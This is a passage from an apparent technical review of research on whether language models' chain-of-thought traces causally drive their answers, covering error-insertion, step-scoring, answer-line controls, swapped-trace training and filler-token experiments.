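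The copies also seem to have prompted new attempts more often than they supplied finished answers. Llama often began to write steps despite the instruction to give only a number. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote full working, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a number. One problem asks how long 720 grams of food will last if 3 cats each eat 60 grams twice a day. The original trace left out the multiplication by 3 and answered 6 days. After the copy, Llama reworked the problem with all three cats and got 2. When Llama had enough room to write, copying from the single best position and layer recovered 80% of problems, close to its ordinary accuracy with steps.

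A later paper, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), complicates this explanation. The researchers extended the test to 25 tasks and found that, on average, only 17% of the copies from Llama and 28% of those from Qwen worked. For each question, they averaged the activity that had worked and subtracted half the average of the activity that had failed. They then turned the model's activity towards the result before it answered. This raised Llama's accuracy on number-only or answer-only prompts from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for ordinary traces. A single adjustment for a whole task left accuracy at 46%, but it should have worked as well if the question-specific adjustments had only encouraged Llama to write steps.

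So the activity contains something specific to each question. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find out which copies worked, and a model solving a new problem doesn't have the answer. The two papers make it plausible that a model could write a wrong step while holding information that leads to the right answer. They don't show that models use this information when they recover from an error.

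### Comparing inserted and natural errors

In the experiment by Yee and colleagues, hidden recoveries made up more than half of Claude's responses to inserted errors. In the search by Arcuschin and colleagues, silent corrections made up at most 2.14% of correct responses. These percentages have different denominators, since every trace in the experiment contained an error, while most of the correct responses in the search presumably contained none.

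Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and makes an error that matters in 20 of them. It silently corrects the error in 10 and answers the other 10 incorrectly. It recovers from half of its errors, but silent corrections make up only 10 of its 990 correct responses, or about 1%. The two studies could therefore both be right even if models recovered from natural and inserted errors equally often.

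Inserted errors are probably easier for a model to correct than its own. Yee and colleagues inserted errors into problems that the model had already solved, so it could probably produce the right number again. A model's own errors are more common on problems it finds hard. If it wrote a wrong number because its calculation favoured that number, calculating again may well give the same result. Word choice is partly random, though, so a model sometimes writes a number to which it gave a low probability. That kind of error should be as easy to correct as an inserted one. Some insertions also look nothing like natural mistakes. Jia and Mu acknowledge that no model would spontaneously write some of the misleading remarks they used.

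Recall can't account for all recoveries from inserted errors. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning models in the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases with the inserted error still uncorrected in their reasoning. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. They also recovered on newly written, unpublished problems. This is strong evidence that recovering without openly correcting the error doesn't depend on having seen the answer, at least when someone else has supplied the error.

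The evidence on natural errors is much weaker. Yee and colleagues examined 74 faulty traces that GPT-4 had written by itself. Seven contained a calculation error that the model carried forward, and in another six the model tried to skip steps in a way that resembled the hidden recoveries. This shows that similar errors occur naturally, but not how often a model recovers from them.

A model may also fail to correct an error it can recognise. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models responded to errors in their own output and to errors from outside. On one set of word problems, the models used 179.5% more words and phrases that signal a correction when the error came from outside. Adding "Wait" after an error in a model's own output led it to make some of the corrections it had missed. So a wrong answer that follows an error the model made itself doesn't show that the model lacked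 the knowledge to fix it.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) measures correction separately for artificial errors and for errors from a model's own traces, because a model that can fix one kind may not be able to fix the other. A similar comparison could show how much of the difference is real. Researchers could collect a model's own calculation errors, have the model continue many times from just after each error, and count the visible and hidden recoveries. They could then insert errors of the same size into problems of similar difficulty that the model had solved, and count the recoveries again. If hidden recoveries were equally common in both groups, the different denominators would be enough to explain the published results.

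## Editing a finished trace

Researchers can insert a mistake into one step of a trace and either leave the later steps unchanged or delete them. They then ask for the answer immediately to keep the model from repairing the mistake.

After editing a step, we can keep the text that follows it or cut it, and both options have drawbacks. Suppose the trace for the pen problem reads "4 × 6 = 24. 24 + 5 = 29," and we change the first 24 to 26. If we keep the second sentence, the trace still contains the right answer. If we cut it, the model has to do the last addition itself, and we don't learn how it would have used that sentence.

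### Direct and indirect effects

A question and its trace normally lead to the same answer, so it is hard to tell which one the model is using. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by pairing a question with the trace for a different question. In one example, the question is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the trace ends with the conclusion that they represent different things. An altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune, and its trace ends with the conclusion that Neptune and Poseidon have similar roles.

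Let X₀ and R₀ be the original question and its trace, and X₁ and R₁ the altered question and its trace. Y₀₁ is the model's answer when it reads X₀ with R₁, and Y₁₀ its answer when it reads X₁ with R₀. If Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

direct effect = average of [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₁₀)]

indirect effect = average of [Acc(Y₀₀) − Acc(Y₀₁)].

In the pen problem, the altered question could have 8 loose pens, so its trace would end in 32. A model given the original question with this trace will answer 29 if it relies on the question and 32 if it relies on the trace. Many answers of 32 would produce a large indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, we keep the trace that ends in 29 and change the question to 8 loose pens. Paul and colleagues interpret a large direct effect as reliance on the question. This interpretation holds only if "correct" still means 29, the answer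 to the original question.

The table shows their results for two OpenAI models, in percentage points.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy with own trace | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4 | StrategyQA | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |

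On GSM8K, ChatGPT lost most of its accuracy when the trace was swapped, but almost none when the question was swapped. Paul and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 often labeled the swapped-in steps incorrect and then wrote correct ones, which partly explains why the wrong trace affected it less. So a model given a fixed trace can still correct the reasoning, unless the researchers also stop it from writing anything before its answer.

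ChatGPT's indirect effect fell from 65.6 on two-step problems to 21 on six-step problems. Paul and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning is less faithful, meaning that the model uses its steps less reliably. A simpler possible explanation is that the model solves fewer of the long problems, which would shrink the indirect effect because it can't be larger than the model's accuracy with the original trace.

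These effects describe whole traces. To find out which steps matter, we have to change them individually.

### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

A step is necessary for an answer if changing only that step changes the answer. It is sufficient if it can still lead the model to the answer when the other steps no longer do.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn these ideas into probabilities, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If y is the correct answer, a step's probability of necessity is

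PN = P(the answer is not y after we replace the step | the original trace led to y).

They define sufficiency for the whole trace instead of a single step:

PS = P(the answer is y after we insert the trace | the answer was not y without it).

One of their examples is the question "Compute 99² + 99 + 1 in your head." A trace could rewrite this as 99 × 100 + 1 and get 9,901. If it also squared 99 and added the terms one by one, it would still be sufficient but would contain unnecessary steps. Such steps seem to be common. In one test on GSM8K, Yu and colleagues removed low-scoring steps and shortened the average trace from 8.1 steps to 2.0, with no loss of accuracy.

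A model may use a step even if the step is unnecessary. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) designed a score to detect such steps. In a post about the work, they compare steps to the logical connectives "and" and "or". If the answer needs both a step and the earlier ones, changing any of them will change the answer. If either the step or the earlier ones are enough on their own, changing one may do nothing, because the other still leads to the answer. A test of necessity alone would then wrongly classify the step as unused.

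### A score for each step

Let s be the step, C the steps before it, and y\* the answer the model gave after its full trace. A prime marks an altered version. To score the step, Zhao and colleagues cut the trace off after s, add the words "The final result is", and read the probability that the model gives to y\*. They calculate

necessity = P(y\* | C, s) − P(y\* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y\* | C′, s) − P(y\* | C′, s′)

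score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|).

The researchers leave the question unchanged. To alter a step, they add a random nonzero integer from −3 to 3 to each number in it. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it. They use absolute values because a step that pulls the model away from y\* has also influenced it.

Suppose the pen trace contains two complete calculations of the answer: "4 × 6 = 24, and 24 + 5 = 29. Check: the loose pens are one short of a fifth box, and 5 × 6 − 1 = 29." The table gives made-up probabilities that two models answer 29. One model can use either calculation, and the other doesn't use the check.

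| Calculation | Check | Model that can use either route | Model that ignores the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Intact | Altered | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Altered | Intact | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Altered | Altered | 0.10 | 0.10 |

When the calculation is intact, altering the check lowers the probability by 0.03 in the model that can use the check and by nothing in the other, so necessity hardly distinguishes the two models. When the calculation has been altered, altering the check as well lowers the probability by another 0.80 in the first model and has no effect in the second. The check's score is the average of these two effects, which is ½ (0.03 + 0.80) = 0.415 in the first model and 0 in the second.

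Testing one step at a time can mislead, as it did when Olmo could get a carry from either of two lines. In the model that can use either route, altering the calculation alone causes a drop of 0.08 and altering the check alone causes a drop of 0.03, but altering both causes a drop of 0.88.

### How many steps matter?

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it has little effect on the answer, and use a score of 0.005 as the threshold for their main results. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. When a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved problems from AIME, a harder competition, only 6.4% of its steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7.

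Some of the low-scoring steps look like careful checking. In one problem, a model works out that the side of an octagon is 4.14 inches, writes "Wait", recalculates with more decimal places, and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the check scored below 0.005.

But a low score has other possible causes. Zhao and colleagues score one sentence at a time and alter everything before it, including earlier sentences of the same check. So a check might be sufficient as a whole even if no single sentence in it is. They have some evidence against this. When they altered only the steps before a low-scoring check and left the whole check intact, they could still turn right answers into wrong ones.

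A different problem is that early steps can score too low. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the first is 4 × 6 = 24. If we ask the model for the final result right after that step, it might give the right answer a probability of 1% whether the step contains 24 or 26. The step would then score almost zero, even though all the later steps build on it. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average.

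Removing steps is a useful check on the scores. When the researchers took out the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, it kept most of its accuracy, whereas taking out high-scoring steps quickly made it worse. So the score does identify many steps that the model can do without. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on shortened traces, and its average trace on MATH went from 732 tokens to 488 while accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction to about 67%, or by a third.)

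Other studies disagree about how often a single step matters. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removes one step at a time and reports that 74% to 88% of steps were necessary for OpenAI's o4-mini on five of six tasks. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found no useful pattern when it deleted or altered one step at a time. It attributes this to redundancy, since the model could recover the answer from other steps. The studies used different models and tasks, but redundancy could explain much of the disagreement. Many steps will be necessary in a short trace with one route to the answer, but perhaps almost none in a long trace that repeats and checks itself.

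### Where in the trace edits matter most

In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to 32, and cut off everything after it. They then measured the model's margin, meaning how strongly it preferred the right answer to the best alternative. If M is the margin with the clean trace and M′ the margin with the corrupted one, their score is

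100 × (M − M′) / |M|.

A score of 100 means the corruption removed the whole margin, and a score near zero means it had little effect. Ye and colleagues report that the effect peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a trace and then declines. They suggest models could safely leave out the steps after the peak.

Their results support the decline less well than this suggests. They tested three models on three tasks, and by their step counts the peak falls between 63% and 100% of the way through. Only three of the nine peaks are in the 70% to 85% range. For two models on one task, corrupting the last step mattered most, so there was no later decline to observe. The researchers also acknowledge that a low score may mean either that the model relies little on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough.

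One model, Gemma 2 9B, was right 99% of the time on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. But its average score was −52.5, because corrupting its traces made it more confident in the right answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that Gemma had computed its answer beforehand and that the trace only interfered. The score isn't evidence that the trace had no causal role, since it would have been close to zero if Gemma had ignored the trace.

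*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested steps written after the model's preferred answer had apparently stopped changing. Replacing the text of these steps lowered accuracy by 0.002, while replacing similar steps nearby lowered it by 0.020. We would expect the smaller drop if the steps written after the answer settled were unnecessary. But replacing the comparison steps also had little effect, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the two kinds of step differ.

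### The line that states the answer

Late steps may seem important simply because they contain the answer. Garcia (2026) argues in *The Last Word Often Wins* that many corruption tests find where a trace states its answer, which may not be where the useful calculation is.

Garcia gave Qwen 2.5-3B worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each ending with a line such as "The answer is 24." A program corrupted a third of a solution by swapping words and symbols such as plus and minus and adding one to numbers. Corrupting the last third cut accuracy from 0.97 to 0.21, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. A researcher might conclude that the model did its important reasoning at the end.

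Garcia then removed the answer line and kept the rest of the solution. Corrupting the last third now reduced accuracy by only 0.04, from 0.96 to 0.92. Corrupting the middle third caused the largest drop, 0.063. The 0.96 and 0.92 come from 300 problems, and the earlier 0.97 and 0.21 come from 100.

So without the answer line, the model did not depend on any single third of the steps. But it was still using the trace, because it solved only 6% of the problems from the question alone. It could presumably recompute a corrupted result from the question and the remaining correct steps.

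To compare the influence of the steps with that of the answer line, Garcia varied them separately.

| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5-3B, correct steps** | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Qwen 2.5-3B, wrong steps** | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| **Qwen3-8B, correct steps** | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| **Qwen3-8B, wrong steps** | 0.99 | 0.05 |

Wrong steps made very little difference when the line was correct. Correct steps made both models less likely to follow a wrong line, and raised the smaller model's accuracy from 0.02 to 0.40. Garcia is therefore right that the line matters more, but the steps still had some influence.

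Smaller models usually gave the wrong answer stated in the last line, even after reading correct steps. Their rates ranged from 0.63 for Qwen 2.5-3B to 1.00 for Qwen 2.5-7B, except for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), whose rate was 0.47. The rate for Qwen 2.5-32B was 0.01, but part of that contrast comes from the wording, because the 7-billion-parameter model saw a more forceful wrong ending. When every model saw the simpler ending, the rates were 0.59 at 7 billion parameters, 0.06 at 14 billion and 0.01 at 32 billion. The objection may therefore matter less for the largest models, which Garcia did not test.

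The position of the line matters as well as its content. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it in 2% of cases, down from 59%.

A model can copy the answer from the last line of a finished trace and still need the earlier steps to reach an answer when it writes the trace itself. These results therefore don't show that models ignore their steps while writing them. Garcia also stopped Qwen 2.5-3B partway through its own traces and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 27% after three and 56% after a complete trace.

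The objection applies most directly to tests that keep the end of the trace. Garcia presents the experiment as a replication of Lanham and colleagues, but Lanham and colleagues had the model write a new ending, so it had no old answer line to copy. Zhao and colleagues also cut the trace off after the step they score, but that step may state the answer. A step like "So there are 29 pens" could score highly on sufficiency just because the model can copy the 29.

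### Controls for the answer line

Garcia proposes three controls for corruption studies:

- Ask the question without any trace. If the model does nearly as well, an answer that survives corruption says little about the steps, because the model may not have needed them.
- Record where the traces state their answers. If they all do so in the same place, the apparent importance of that place may come from the answer line.
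- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results. A study that tests only the end can't tell whether the model needs the calculation there or the answer.

When a trace ends with an answer line, Garcia recommends replacing that line with a neutral sentence and repeating the test. If a different part of the trace is now the most sensitive, the answer line probably caused the original result.

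Choosing a neutral sentence is hard. When Garcia first used "Therefore. Let me verify this computation," Qwen 2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. "The calculation above gives the result" worked better, but the model's accuracy before any corruption still fell from 0.61 to 0.27. Moving the line to a header may be a better control, since accuracy stayed at about 0.93.

The controls also need to cover more than the last line, because a trace may state its answer several times, and a model that can't copy it from one place may copy it from another. Changing every statement of the answer together is safer.

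### Backup routes

Even a well-controlled edit may change the way the model works. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, a study from Brown University, tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used three-digit additions with traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace contains

111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

The team changed one number in the trace, for example making the second sum "611 + 30", and looked at what the model wrote next. A model that uses the written number should write 641. On average across five places in the trace, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time.

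In one of these tests, the model only had to copy the total from the previous line. It copied the altered total about half the time and otherwise gave the original one. Kang and colleagues conclude that in at least half the cases the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. This conclusion is too strong, because the trace still contained "541 + 5", and the model could have added those numbers again.

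The main question is whether the model would have used the number if nobody had changed it. To find out, the researchers recorded the model's attention patterns on unedited additions and imposed them on the edited traces, so the model had to draw information from the same places as usual.

For the second sum, the model followed the altered number 21.1% of the time when its attention was free to change, and 73.3% of the time when its attention was held to the ordinary patterns. Imposing patterns from other edited traces gave 14.7%, so fixing the attention doesn't by itself explain the increase. The best explanation is that the model normally uses the written number, but relies on other information when the number looks wrong. Researchers already knew that disabling part of a network can cause other parts to compensate, and in this experiment a single wrong digit was enough to cause compensation.

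A second experiment supports this explanation. Kang and colleagues replaced the model's internal activity for the number at different layers. Replacements in layers 5 to 19 usually produced the altered sum, while earlier and later ones usually left the original. They suggest that the early layers detect an inconsistency and that the model then adjusts its attention. In their account, a later change goes undetected and alters the sum, unless the model has already computed it.

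An unchanged answer therefore doesn't show that the model didn't use the original step, because it may have relied on the step until the edit made it wrong. The effect was weaker at most of the other steps, and the experiment covers one model on one easy task, so we don't know how often this happens elsewhere. It seems most likely on problems where the model has an easy alternative, such as adding the original numbers again.

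Editing the text of a step can also make it look more important than changing the model's internal activity does. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used puzzles in which a model follows a chain of made-up facts from one invented name to the next. When they changed a name in Qwen3-4B's trace and let the model continue, in 88.2% of cases it gave the answer that the new name leads to. When they left the text unchanged and replaced the internal activity for the name in one layer, it did so in 76.9% of cases. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles.

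Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model uses its steps. But the internal test may understate it, because the original name was still in the text, where the network's earlier layers could read it. Even replacing the activity for the fact in the question changed only 83% of answers, so the internal method often did not have its full effect.

Another approach measures a step's effect without inserting errors. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) has the model complete its trace many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, then compares how often it reaches its original answer. In one geometry trace, two self-checking sentences looked almost the same, but only one mattered, raising the probability of the original answer by 0.42. Because the model never sees a wrong step, nothing triggers a backup route.

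This method measures how much a step adds to the text before it, though, so it would give little credit to the check in the pen trace. After "24 + 5 = 29", the model would already answer 29 nearly every time, so adding the check could hardly raise the probability, even if the check alone would be enough to reach the answer.

Zhao and colleagues' score would show that the model can use the check, but not whether it did so in the original trace. Suppose the model normally takes 29 from the calculation and uses the check only when the calculation looks wrong. It would produce the same probabilities as a model that always uses both, 0.90 with only the calculation altered and 0.95 with only the check altered. Altering the calculation may itself cause the model to use the check.

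With the Brown team's method, we could record the model's attention on similar unedited traces, impose it on the pen trace, and change only the calculation, so that it ends in 31. If the model now answers 31, it normally relies on the calculation, and the check was a backup. If it still answers 29, it was already getting enough information from the check or the question. To find out which, we could change the check to end in 31 too. If the model still answered 29, that answer would have to come from the question.

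## Invalid traces that still improve answers

Editing a trace tests whether an answer depends on particular steps. Researchers have also tested whether the steps need to be valid, by giving models invalid reasoning to imitate and checking whether their answers still improve.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

A prompt can include a few solved problems as examples. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote such examples so that the reasoning made no sense. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. A valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

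With valid examples, OpenAI's InstructGPT solved 48.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems. It solved 39.5% with invalid examples and 15.4% with examples that gave only the answers. The invalid examples therefore produced 24.1 of the 33.1 points of improvement over answer-only examples.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test with OpenAI's Codex on 23 harder tasks. On average, Codex scored almost as high with invalid examples as with valid ones, and higher than with examples that gave only answers. They also found that the published examples for at least three of these tasks already contained errors. In one example, −41 became −61 halfway through a calculation that still ended in the right answer, 123.

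But the invalid traces were the examples, not necessarily the model's own. When InstructGPT answered correctly, its trace was almost always valid, so it had copied the step-by-step format but not the bad reasoning. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the final answers, so we don't know whether the same was true of Codex. The examples still had to be relevant. When Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers and wording in the reasoning with material unrelated to the question, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning.

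### Traces from the wrong maze

Training provides more direct evidence, because a model can learn to write invalid traces itself. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained networks with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each network receives the start, the goal and the walls, then writes a trace followed by a plan, which is a list of moves. A plan is correct if it reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even if a shorter path exists.

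The training traces record the steps of A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. It gives each cell n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal. At each step, it moves the cell with the lowest score from the open list to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. If the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5), the trace begins by closing (1, 3), with g = 0 and h = 3. It might then add (1, 4), with g = 1 and h = 2.

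Every line of the trace has an exact meaning, so a program can check the trace by replaying it. The program rejects a trace that enters a wall, jumps to a cell that isn't a neighbour, closes a cell that isn't on the open list, or never reaches the goal. It also rejects a trace whose path differs from the plan.

Networks trained on 500,000 correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct plan. On mazes of winding corridors, one network got 79.9% of plans right, and 97.7% of those had a valid trace. A second network, trained and tested on grids with randomly scattered walls, got 56.2% right, and 81.1% of those had a valid trace.

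The researchers then shuffled the traces between problems, so that each maze kept its own correct plan but got the trace of a different maze. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors | Corridors | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Corridors | Caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| Scattered walls | Scattered walls | – | 56.2 | 89.1 |
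| Scattered walls | Caves | – | 62.1 | 95.4 |

The networks trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they usually did at least as well as the networks trained on correct traces. Repeating the scattered-walls experiment with a different starting point for training, or a different shuffle, gave similar results.

A trace about another maze doesn't contain the path through this one, so the network must get its plan directly from the description of the maze. Yet in the corridor mazes, it did far better than a network trained without traces, which makes this the clearest case of traces that improve answers without supporting them.

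We don't know whether the benefit came from writing a trace during the test or from training on traces. Even a swapped trace follows the rules of some grid, so learning to write one may teach a network which cells are neighbours. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training the network that learned from swapped traces a little further on plans alone. If it quickly solved about 83% of mazes without a trace, most of the benefit would have come from the earlier training.

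The swapped networks may have done better on unfamiliar mazes partly because they finished their traces more reliably. On many mazes, the networks trained on correct traces reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a solution. Malformed lines were the first error in 36% of the traces from the corridor network trained on correct traces, compared with 10% for its swapped counterpart.

Further training that rewarded correct plans raised the accuracy of the scattered-walls network from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct plans with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the corridor network, that share rose by about one percentage point.

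### Wrong facts before right answers

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) reports a similar experiment on models that had already learned language. It used distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions, usually from a larger model. Here, a program wrote the traces instead. A correct trace names the type of question and then quotes the relevant fact from a passage. In the incorrect version, both are wrong, but the final answer is still right.

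One passage lists the employers of Morus Hasratyan, and the question asks where else he worked while at Haigazian University in 1965 and 1966. After training on incorrect traces, Llama 3.2 1B gave his 1959 job at a Royal Air Force college as the fact needed to answer the question. It then correctly answered the History Museum of Armenia, where he worked from 1964 to 1975.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on three sets of questions.

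| Model | Questions | Trained without traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp (overlapping events) | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CoTemp | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CoTemp | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO (web searches) | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI (short stories) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
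| Llama 3.2 1B | bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Bhambri and colleagues conclude that correct traces don't reliably lead to better answers, and the table supports that. The table is weaker evidence that incorrect traces help. Training on incorrect traces beat training without traces in only three of the seven rows, and by a wide margin only for Qwen on MARCO. Training on correct traces beat training without traces in two rows. Most of these questions seem to require little written reasoning.

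The models trained on incorrect traces also didn't always write incorrect ones. On CoTemp, Qwen still quoted the right fact 57% of the time and Llama 3.2 1B 74%. On MARCO, both quoted the right fact more often than the models trained on correct traces. bAbI is the clearest case because neither model ever quoted the right facts there, and both did worse than with no trace.

### How often a right answer has a valid trace

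In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) measured this rate on problems closer to ordinary arithmetic. They trained networks with 124 million parameters on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. A typical problem gives the number of manatees in each salt marsh and describes the organs in each manatee, then asks for the number of organs in each marsh. Arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 21 + 18 = 16.

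The program that generates a problem also records which quantities each step should use. A checker can therefore confirm that a trace defines every name before using it, combines the right quantities, does the arithmetic correctly and ends with the quantity in the question. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more.

When the network had trained only on valid traces, 0.5% of its right answers to 15-operation problems came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23.

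Most of these traces are not evidence that the model reached the answer through steps it didn't write. At 23 operations, 750 right answers had invalid traces. In 352 of them, the checker couldn't parse the text. In another 234, a step used the wrong quantity but the value came out the same. For example, if the desk in the pen problem also held 24 pencils, the model could add the 5 loose pens to the pencils and still get 29. It might have followed its written steps exactly. In 119 more, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero, which removed the error.

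On harder problems, a trace's validity and its answer's correctness diverged more often, but they remained strongly related. At 23 operations, 94% of valid traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A network that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time.

### Clean traces on harder problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained networks on damaged traces. Some networks trained on traces from other problems, as in the maze study. Others trained on traces with the tokens of the opening sentences shuffled and the remaining sentences left readable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

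| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

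The researchers emphasise that the swapped network solved 82% of problems in the familiar range without ever writing a valid trace. But the network with no trace solved 88%, so the swapped traces did not help. Both networks did well on short problems, which they could presumably solve by the direct route. At 20 operations, both scored close to what always answering zero would score, while the network trained on clean traces solved 83%. On these longer problems, most of the gain in accuracy came from the content of the trace.

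This seems to contradict the maze study, where swapped traces helped a lot. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar maze changes the layout of the grid but not its size, while a harder word problem needs more operations in a row. That could explain why networks trained on swapped traces did better on unfamiliar mazes than on longer word problems. It doesn't explain why training on swapped traces worked better than training without traces on familiar mazes but not on familiar word problems. Perhaps the network learned more about the task in general from the maze traces.

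### Meaningless tokens as extra computation

Even a trace without useful content lets the network do more computation before it answers, because it has more tokens to process. Researchers test whether this extra computation helps by placing filler tokens, such as dots, between the question and the answer.

Filler allows less sequential computation than a written trace. A token the model writes can carry a result back to the first layer, but fixed dots can't, so they only add parallel computation. In a network with L layers, at most L layers act in sequence when we insert n dots, compared with up to (n + 1) × L when the network writes n tokens itself.

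Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest trace they had collected for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any of their eight tasks and fell slightly on two. The extra tokens alone therefore can't explain why their model did better with a trace. But the model had not been trained to use dots, so the test doesn't show whether a model could learn to.

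Small networks can learn to use a row of meaningless dots in place of written reasoning steps. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained networks on problems such as 3SUM, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A network can check many groups of three in parallel, and with dots it did almost as well as with written steps. The method worked only when training also included written solutions whose steps could run in parallel, and it did not replace reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained models with a special pause token and found gains when they used it from the start of training, but mixed results when they added it later.

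Some large models now benefit from filler without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) showed DeepSeek V3 five examples with filler, then asked it questions such as what Mozart's age at death plus 93 is. Filler raised its accuracy from 54% to about 72%. On small systems of equations, accuracy rose from 31% to 61%. Counting and the alphabet worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences helped less.

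To test whether the model used the positions of the dots, the researchers copied the internal activity at those positions from one system of equations into another. The model switched to the first problem's answer only 6.4% of the time, but that answer rose from 236th to 15th place among its candidates. Editing the text could not have revealed this effect, because the dots are the same in both problems. The intermediate values also appeared in an order that resembled a single forward pass spread over many positions rather than a written solution.

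The benefit of filler depends heavily on the model and the task. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points on general knowledge and science questions, mostly in smaller models. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), filler helped Qwen3-235B track variables but not do arithmetic, and lists of animals or fruits reduced its accuracy on multiplication to nearly zero. *Think Fast* (2026) tested frontier models on many benchmarks and found practically no overall effect. Repeating the question helped some of them moderately, which suggests that those models benefit more from processing the question again than from empty tokens.

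### Format, partial information and noise

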